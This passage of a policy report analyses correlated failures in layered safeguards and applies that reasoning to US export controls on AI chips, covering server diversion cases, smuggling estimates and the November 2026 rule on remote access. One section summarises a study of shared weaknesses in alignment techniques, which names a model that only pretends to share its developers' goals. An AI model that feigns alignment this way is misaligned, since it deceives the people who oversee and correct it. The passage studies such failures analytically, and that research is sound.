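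The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

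Results for particular pairs of programs show that an unreliable layer can add more protection than a reliable one if it fails on different inputs. Suppose that harm follows only if two programs in a row fail. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs. Version 20, from Irvine, was right 99.9% of the time, but it failed on all 323 of those inputs, so placing it behind version 8 would have prevented none of the failures. Version 22, the least reliable of all, failed ten times as often as version 20, yet it would have caught all but 36 of version 8's failures.

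Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one small program they had studied and did not claim that the method was useless. No input caused more than eight of the 27 versions to fail, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. But the versions did not fail independently, so multiplying their individual failure rates would not give a valid estimate of their combined reliability.

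#### Why some cases are hard for everyone

A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation that needs no copying or contact between programmers. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input. Averaged over all inputs, one program fails with probability E[θ], and two separately written programs both fail with probability:

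E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the familiar product. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice programs written separately fail together more often than the product predicts. In their questionnaires, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult, which fits this explanation.

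The same reasoning applies to controls. Suppose that one evasion attempt in ten is skilful and gets past any given layer 55% of the time, while the other nine are clumsy and get past 5% of the time. Each layer then lets through 10% of attempts overall. Four layers let through 0.9% of attempts, rather than the 0.01% found by multiplying the four overall rates, and almost all of the successful attempts are skilful. An inspector who tested each layer separately against typical attempts would not detect this loss of protection.

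In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together less often than the product of their separate failure rates. Using separate teams is therefore a weaker safeguard than using different methods.

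### Can an extra layer do harm?

In the beta-factor model, an extra layer may add no protection, but it never increases the risk. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra layers can increase it in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a response to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his main arguments. His first example is aircraft engines. A spare engine can keep a plane flying, but it can also explode and destroy the others. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures bring down the aircraft. If each engine also has a 10% chance of failing, far above the real rate, the chance of losing the plane is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines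 for the 777.

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) separates such cascading failures, in which one component damages another, from failures with a common external cause. The beta-factor model fits external causes. Cascades make extra components dangerous, because each added component brings a new way to break the rest. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a 1989 case in which an exploding engine on a DC-10 airliner disabled all three redundant hydraulic systems. For guards, Sagan's equivalent is the insider, since every new recruit might be working for the attackers.

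Sagan's other two arguments concern people who know they have a backup. They may do less because they expect someone else to act, which he calls social shirking. They may also take more risks, which he calls overcompensation. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after two rubber seals in a booster failed in the cold. Managers at the company that made the booster had supported delaying the launch, but changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second seal, which the cold had also weakened. Others blame the decision on pressure to launch, or on rules that had come to allow known dangers.

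Risk specialists accepted that these effects exist but questioned their size. Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so protection falls to zero at six guards. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reran the calculation with each added guard reducing the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Protection then rose much higher and never collapsed. With a 5% reduction, it reached nearly 100% and stayed there. Bunn found no public data to show which calculation is right. He also described benefits that Sagan had left out: a larger force can require two people for every critical task, and one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five. Yellman also thought Sagan had overstated the dangers.

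Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's three arguments, which concern insiders, shirking and overcompensation. In the simulation, adding guards reduced security because of the insider threat. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, especially that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed as their number grew.

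Sagan's case shows that an added layer can do harm, but not that it usually does. An added AI control could do harm if a data centre skipped its customer checks because the chip seller had already made some, or if an official approved a riskier sale because another control would still apply. A government can look for that behaviour before it assumes that a new layer adds any protection.

### The same reasoning applied to AI alignment

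Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that don't cause harm. They listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and judged which techniques each condition would defeat. In their judgment, the same five conditions would defeat three techniques that fit easily into current training methods: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

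Another pair, debate and representation engineering, overlapped much less. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that using both would cover six of the seven weaknesses. The exception is a model that learns the wrong lesson from its training and behaves dangerously in new situations. They conclude that a technique with unusual weaknesses often deserves research funding ahead of a more reliable one that duplicates existing protection. Versions 20 and 22 support the same conclusion.

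Dung and Mai's method can be applied to export controls by listing the layers in rows and the possible causes of failure in columns, then looking for causes that defeat many layers. They found that easily adopted techniques share weaknesses, which is also a reason to check whether the same is true of controls that a government adds easily by reusing existing rules and staff. Their judgements about specific techniques don't carry over, because a customs check and a training method fail for unrelated reasons. They call their analysis exploratory, and their table doesn't supply a β because it records whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely that condition is. They also study techniques meant to protect the same system, whereas controls on chips and weights often sit on different routes, so their failure probabilities would not multiply even if the failures were fully independent.

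### An evader who looks for the shared weakness

An evader, unlike a flood, can choose a time when every layer is vulnerable. Bunn notes that security is harder than safety because intelligent attackers may think of a strategy that never occurred to the designers.

This changes what the numbers mean. In the four-layer example with β = 0.1, the 1% chance of total failure describes random accidents. If the common cause is a lasting flaw, such as a type of forged document that all four layers accept, an evader who discovers it gets through every time until somebody fixes it. In the other example, one in ten attempts was skilful and 0.9% of all attempts passed four layers, but an evader who makes only skilful attempts succeeds 9% of the time. An evader can also create a new link between layers, for instance by bribing someone whose work affects two of them.

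Past failure rates are a poor guide here too because, unlike a pump whose design fault has been fixed, a smuggling network that loses one method looks for another. But evaders often cannot see how a control works or why an attempt failed, and defenders can make a shared weakness harder to find by varying inspections at random or keeping some checks secret.

### Testing whether layers are independent

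An analyst without a measured β can still ask what two layers have in common. Five kinds of difference between layers matter most, and the failures in the last column are hypothetical examples.

| What should differ | Question to ask | How both layers could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Do separate organisations run them? | One bribed manager approves a buyer for both |
| Information | Does each have its own evidence about the customer? | Both consult a list that omits a new subsidiary |
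| Technology | Could one technical flaw defeat both? | Both use location software with the same bug |
| Legal authority | Could one ruling, repeal or waiver suspend both? | A court narrows the law on which both rest |
| Incentives | Do the people in charge gain from different outcomes? | Both operators earn more when they approve a sale |

Having different organizations run two layers is little evidence that the layers are independent if their answers in the other rows are the same. A good practical test is the standard definition of independence, which Knight and Leveson used: learning that one layer had failed would not change the estimated chance that the next one fails. For example, if a bank simply relies on an exporter's approval of a customer, the bank's check should hardly count as a separate layer.

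Mock attacks can test estimates of how much protection is lost, provided that testers attack the whole sequence of layers rather than each layer alone. American nuclear plants already run exercises in which a mock assault force fights the guards, using lasers in place of bullets. In the four-layer example, the chance of at least one complete breach in 300 representative attempts is 95% if β is 0.1, but only 3% if the layers are independent. This kind of test cannot measure much rarer failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

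Independence also has drawbacks, most obviously that each agency has less information. Two agencies that share their files can each recognise a front company that the other has caught, but a false clearance in the shared file will mislead both. They can keep most of the benefit by sharing warnings but deciding separately whether to approve.

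## How do restricted chips reach barred buyers?

Smugglers divert advanced chips to China from other countries, and since January 2026 the US government has also licensed some direct sales. Smuggling has left a long public record because AI servers are heavy and expensive, and moving them takes invoices, warehouses and freight agents.

### A diversion, step by step

The best-described case concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China: Wally Liaw, one of the company's founders; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme without naming the company.

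Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use, and the group produced false records to get the orders past the manufacturer's compliance staff. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its site in Taiwan and then delivered them to the company. The company had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. The company ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

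By the time of the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, the real servers had gone and the group had put thousands of non-working replicas in their place. It later used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Different organisations ran the two checks, but the same replicas could pass both unless an inspector switched them on.

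Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. A simple calculation before delivery might have raised suspicion. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In most of the alleged cases he reviews, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for.

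Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says that nobody in its current top management knew of the scheme and that it is cooperating with the investigation. In December prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the case, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

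Other alleged schemes differ in their last steps. The Cipher Brief repeats a December 2025 report that smugglers equipped data centres in Southeast Asia, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled them rack by rack and shipped the servers to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An inspector would have seen working machines in the right place. Insiders can also help. In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over server exports to China (ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026)).

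Some buyers need only a few chips. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth a total of $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are far smaller than those in the Super Micro case, partly because C4ADS could count only chips named in the documents.

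### How many chips get through?

For years Nvidia dismissed reports of chip smuggling as "tall tales" and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). But on November 30, 2026, it announced expanded export-control and national security programmes, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). It has also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

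*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most openly documented estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated that figure in two ways. The first started with publicly alleged diversions, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of dealers selling smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 sellers, but knew the sales volumes of only a few. The diversion method gave a median of 530,000 and the resale method 700,000.

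The share of smuggling that investigators detect is the weakest input to the estimate. If they detect 80%, the true total is 1.25 times the known cases, but if they detect 10%, it is ten times the known cases. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion, and says the evidence cannot establish the true share. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total in known cases, and Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips.

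Earlier estimates fall in a similar range, but they are not independent. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate the total for 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its resale calculation. An error in CNAS's assumptions about dealers could therefore affect all three estimates.

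#### The argument from trade statistics

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, first reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by power draw, had ended up in China. The figure excludes the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. It comes from a database of chip production and destinations that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

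*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) provides part of the supporting evidence. China's customs records show 75 times more servers by value arriving from Taiwan than Taiwan's records show leaving for China. The figures differ because Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

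On its own, the gap shows only that servers pass through third countries. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that trade records never match exactly, and that the customs category includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. They argue that many are AI servers because servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which they consider too high for anything else.

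They put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, they would draw 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The 1.5 gigawatts also covers earlier years, but checking the remainder requires SemiAnalysis's private data. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is re-export from the United States, but they publish no figures for it. If they are right, stricter licensing for Southeast Asia would not affect that source.

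Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts SemiAnalysis's power figure into a number of chips by assuming 1 kilowatt per chip. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the total is 750,000. That is consistent with Epoch AI's count of 466,000 actual chips by the end of 2025, because SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of another year.

| Estimate | Amount smuggled (90% range) | Period | Main weakness |
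|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) | 2024 | Few dealers' sales are known |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 2024–2025 | Builds on the CNAS figure |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | To end of 2025 | Share of smuggling detected is a guess |
| Patel and colleagues | More than 1.5 gigawatts (no range) | To November 2026 | Most of the data is private |

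### What smuggling costs the buyer

Smuggled chips usually sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so a buyer gets between half and two-thirds as many chips for the same money. The mark-up varies widely. One dealer charged $103 million for chips that cost about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, while another charged $230 million for chips that cost $180 million.

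Renting can cost even more. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on Chinese financing documents describing an August deal by Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, to rent 32 Super Micro servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers contain Nvidia B300s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful chips and need a US licence for sale to China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, gives the price as 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg put that at roughly four and a half times the American rate.

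The owner named in the documents is Lingmeixin, a Beijing drone distributor. It borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank to buy the servers, using the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. The seller deals mainly in alcoholic drinks, and the documents don't show where it got the servers.

Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner and took no part in the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained an American licence. Nvidia and Super Micro say they do no business with the companies involved. The White House has separately accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on banned chips.

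Nvidia also said that it gives the companies no support. Without that support, a buyer must find another way to repair or replace faulty parts. This matters most in a large training run, where one failure can interrupt thousands of chips.

Barred buyers are also limited by buying chips in small lots. A dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. At eight chips per server, the servers in the Moonshot documents hold 256 chips. That is about a hundredth of the number OpenAI used to train GPT-4, though each chip is several times as fast. But Epoch AI estimates that the orders in the Super Micro case contained about 80,000 chips. If even a quarter went to one company, it could have built a cluster large enough for frontier training. The published charges don't show how the chips were divided among customers.

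### The licensed route

A company that can buy chips legally avoids these costs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule covers chips below two limits, one on memory speed and one on total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 against a limit of 21,000, but the B300 is well over 30,000.

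The 50% volume cap is measured in computing power (TPP) rather than number of chips. For each product, the TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of the TPP shipped to American users since the product first went on sale. A chip that has sold well in the United States for years therefore has a large export allowance, which grows with each additional American sale.

An independent laboratory in the United States must also test at least a sample of the chips in each shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the US and no financial interest in the sale. The test shows whether the chips are more powerful than the licence allows, but it does not show who will use them. BIS relies on paperwork from the seller for that information. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any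 customers in China and seven other countries who will use the chips remotely.

Few chips have reached China this way. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to AI Central, which attributes the delay partly to Beijing steering buyers towards domestic chips. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had arrived by November. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so this is 6% of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. The orders in the Super Micro case alone were for twice as many chips.

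Legal sales might still draw customers away from smugglers. In April 2025, the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in China over the next three months. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when the United States relented in July, though China soon restricted H20 imports itself. The H200 may be a poor substitute for what smugglers now offer, because buyers have moved on to newer chips such as the B200 and B300. If so, licensed H200 sales add to China's supply without replacing many smuggled chips.

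### What BIS can inspect

BIS verifies deliveries through end-use checks, which are visits to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. A December 2024 Senate report found that BIS had only 11 export control officers posted around the world to make these checks (Fortune 2024). It also lacked Chinese speakers and specialists on China. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove gave the same figure at a House hearing in June 2026 (New Kerala 2026). If each officer made two visits a week, together they would make about 1,100 a year, covering every kind of controlled product, not only chips.

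The officers face well-funded smugglers. CNAS (2025) calculated that the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases were more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement, which had shrunk in real terms while the bureau's duties grew. Licensed sales of H200s add to the work, because checking on the chips means visiting sites inside China. At the June hearing, lawmakers asked whether Chinese authorities were delaying these visits. David Peters, the BIS enforcement chief, said he had not yet seen evidence of long delays, and that new money would pay for more agents, analysts and overseas officers.

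BIS can punish companies with assets in the United States more effectively. In the year to May 2026 it announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent illegally to China, according to Fortune (2026). The largest was $252 million against Applied Materials, which had shipped $126 million of chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary. A fine of twice the value of the goods gives an established manufacturer a strong reason to check its customers, but it deters a front company much less, because the front company can close and reopen under another name.

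BIS could use its small staff more efficiently by inspecting the most suspicious buyers first. To help identify them, CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that only certified distributors sell advanced chips, that only approved logistics firms carry them, and that these firms tell BIS whenever a shipment fails to arrive on time. Such reports would expose a shipment that disappeared on the way to its declared buyer. In the Super Micro case, however, the declared buyer took delivery before sending the servers on, so BIS would also need to check them after delivery, either through repeat visits or by verifying the chips' location remotely.

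## Does renting computing power abroad cancel the controls on chips?

A chip can stay in the data centre that ordered it while a company in China rents all of its computing power. Inspections and location checks would find the chip where it should be. This was also usually legal until November 2026, so a Chinese company that could not buy certain Nvidia chips could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand.

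The licence rules applied to the hardware. A seller generally needed no licence to supply a Malaysian data centre unless the owner, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The data centre could then rent the chips to any customer that was not blacklisted, because BIS did not regulate computing power sold over a network. BIS took that position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

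When a chip sale needed a licence, BIS could restrict remote use as a condition of that licence. Its January 2026 terms for selling chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) require the buyer to screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. A sale to Malaysia usually needed no licence, so BIS had nothing to attach such a condition to.

Some earlier rentals may still lead to legal disputes. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies.

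### How much computing power Chinese companies rented

The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. US officials also suspect it of smuggling, which it denies. Grunewald cites reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Its reported imports are more than three times the number of licensed H200s that he thinks have reached mainland China. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a related Malaysian company, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore.

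Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total at the end of 2025, or 660,000 H100-equivalents out of nearly 2 million, which gives a rough way to split Grunewald's figure. Even if "almost half" means 47%, the share left for rented chips depends on whether Epoch AI's total includes chips outside China.

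| Source of China's AI computing power (rough calculation) | If the total includes rented chips | If it leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 33% | 27% |
| Rented abroad | 14% | 20% |
| Licensed, domestic and other | 53% | 53% |

By this calculation, Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of 270,000 to 510,000 H100s. The true figure could easily lie outside that range, because the two estimates are almost a year apart and Epoch AI's figure for smuggling is very uncertain. Megaspeed's imports at least make the result plausible, since 136,000 chips of about the H100's power would be a quarter to a half of the estimated total.

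So renting had weakened the chip controls without cancelling them, but it could have grown much further. Malaysia's trade minister says that country alone has 117 data centres with a combined maximum power demand of 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). Many of these are approved projects that may never reach full size. Even so, a twentieth of that power, if it went to Chinese AI companies, could run nearly 590,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, more than the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

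#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made rented chips a political problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that K3's benchmark results came close to those of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. After the release, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

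The first accusation describes a breach of the chip controls, but the second may describe a lawful contract, depending on who owned the Thai company and how it got its chips. The official had not coordinated the statement with the Commerce Department. No public evidence shows how much of K3's training took place in Thailand and how much in China, or how many chips Moonshot used. K3 is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company could train a near-frontier model under the controls, but poor evidence of how much rented computing power contributed.

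A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began to draw up two lists: countries where black markets move chips into China, and countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. Stanciuc points out that the second list was unusual work for an enforcement office, because using chips remotely was not necessarily illegal.

### What the November rule requires

The Commerce Department had shelved earlier drafts, including one that would have limited chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The new rule is an "interim final rule", which means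 that it applied at once and BIS is taking comments afterwards, until January 19, 2027.

The rule requires a licence to supply chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to barred companies. Lawyers call this an end-use control because it depends on how the goods will be used. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. The rule is narrower than some summaries suggest, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which describe it as treating remote access as an export.

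Tying the new control to goods helps with a legal weakness. Stanciuc reported in August that BIS might lack the power to regulate cloud contracts, since Congress gave it authority over the movement of goods. The control also covers chips that never move again, because export law counts a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. If a data centre in Johor buys chips for Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, the operator needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original sale. A foreign manufacturer also cannot free a chip from the rule by building it into its own server, although export law exempts many other American parts when they make up a small enough share of a foreign product.

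The rule identifies barred customers by the headquarters test that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already applies to chip sales. A Chinese company's office in Singapore therefore still counts as Chinese, and so does a company based in Hong Kong. The rule does not ban large rentals outright, because BIS will review licence applications case by case.

Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should worry an operator that needs new chips every year more than one that already has all the chips it wants, although BIS could also put the latter on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Sellers with shipments already on the way had until December 21 to complete them, under certain conditions.

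The rule's end-use control exempts commercial recommender systems. Its second, simpler control requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the second control if the supplier reports monthly, but the end-use control still applies to them. An American cloud company in Johor therefore still needs a licence to receive chips for a large Chinese tenant. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

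The same document removed the unenforced licence requirement for model weights.

### How much fits under the threshold

A "significant" volume of computing power means more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a data centre can supply about 760 of them without reaching the limit:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759

That is about 95 eight-chip servers. B300s have a TPP of well over 30,000 each, so the limit is fewer than 400 of them. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) puts the weakest chips that BIS controls on TPP alone at 4,800, so the limit for those is 2,500 chips. Because the limit is set in TPP rather than number of chips, the computing power it allows stays roughly constant as chips improve.

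TPP multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so with the 16-bit numbers common in training, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Training runs usually achieve well below the full speed; at 40% of it, a model of GPT-4's generation (10²⁵ operations) would take:

10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or just over a year

A frontier developer in 2026 needs far more computing than that and cannot wait a year for it, so the threshold does restrict the training of leading models. It restricts running them less. The invented model with 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token answer. Even at 10% of full speed, a block of chips just under the threshold could produce about 32 million such answers a day. A service with 100 million users asking ten questions each per day would need about 31 such blocks, but a start-up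 or a hacking unit could manage with one.

Those blocks could be in different places. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that aren't linked each have their own allowance, and the firm advises operators to consider whether to separate their Chinese customers' computing from the rest. This loophole is of limited use for training, because chips that train one model must exchange results constantly, and the network that lets them do so would probably make the sites "linked". A model can answer questions without such a network, because each site can hold its own copy. Ten sites with 700 H100s each could serve customers almost as well as one site with 7,000.

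According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training models at home and running the finished models overseas. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold is much better at preventing training than at preventing running.

The law firms also describe the count differently. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power supplied to barred "companies", which suggests that a data centre must add up what it supplies to all its Chinese customers. Wiley writes of supply to "an entity", which could mean that each customer is counted separately. Under the second reading, a large data centre could rent 700 chips to each of twenty Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up as issues for industry to raise in its comments.

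### Which gaps remain

| Possible gap | What the rule provides | How far it closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Renting below the threshold | Applies only above 12 million TPP | Open by design |
| Splitting a rental between sites | Adds up linked data centres | Closed for networked sites, open for separate ones |
| Renting through a middleman | Covers "direct or indirect" access | Closed if the supplier finds out |
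| Hiding Chinese ownership | Tests headquarters; requires checks on ownership and control | Partly closed |
| Describing the work as product recommendations | Exempts commercial recommender systems | Depends on checking what the chips do |
| Using data centres inside the United States | Covers exports, reexports and transfers abroad | Open |

Ownership complicates the controls because the people who control a company may not live where it is headquartered. Grunewald recounts that when *New York Times* reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. Alibaba had reportedly lent the company money and taken its Malaysian business as security. BIS now requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers. But the licence requirement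 depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered, and a Chinese individual who owns a Singapore firm is not a parent company. A supplier that discovers such an owner has found a warning sign that needs explaining, but may still conclude that it needs no licence.

The recommender exemption raises a different problem, because chips used to recommend videos or products are equally suited to training a chatbot. A data centre can check a customer's identity once, when the contract is signed, but to verify that the customer uses the chips only for recommendations, it has to know what the customer runs on them from week to week. Many operators cannot see that, and customers have good commercial reasons to keep it private.

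The clearest gap in the chip controls is data centres on American soil. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may lawfully build one in the United States and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap.

### Renting compared with owning

Until the rule, a rented chip could do the same work for a Chinese company as a smuggled one, and was often better maintained. Rented access is easier to cut off if the US government objects, because a data centre in Malaysia can close a customer's account in minutes and the chips stay in Malaysia, whereas an American agency cannot repossess a smuggled server in Qingyang.

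Authorities can cut off access to rented chips, which limits the total loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one Chinese company smuggles in 10,000 chips and uses them for four years, while another rents 10,000 until the authorities cut it off after one year. The first gets 40,000 chip-years of computing and the second gets 10,000. The renter also has to find other chips in the middle of its work.

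A renter that loses access keeps whatever it has already made. A company that has finished training in Johor can copy the weights to Beijing before anyone closes the account. Cutting off access in time therefore matters more than having the power to cut it off, and doing so in time requires somebody to be watching. A rental leaves records such as contracts, invoices and payments in a country that may cooperate with Washington, but until August 2026 BIS had little reason to collect these records because most of the transactions were legal.

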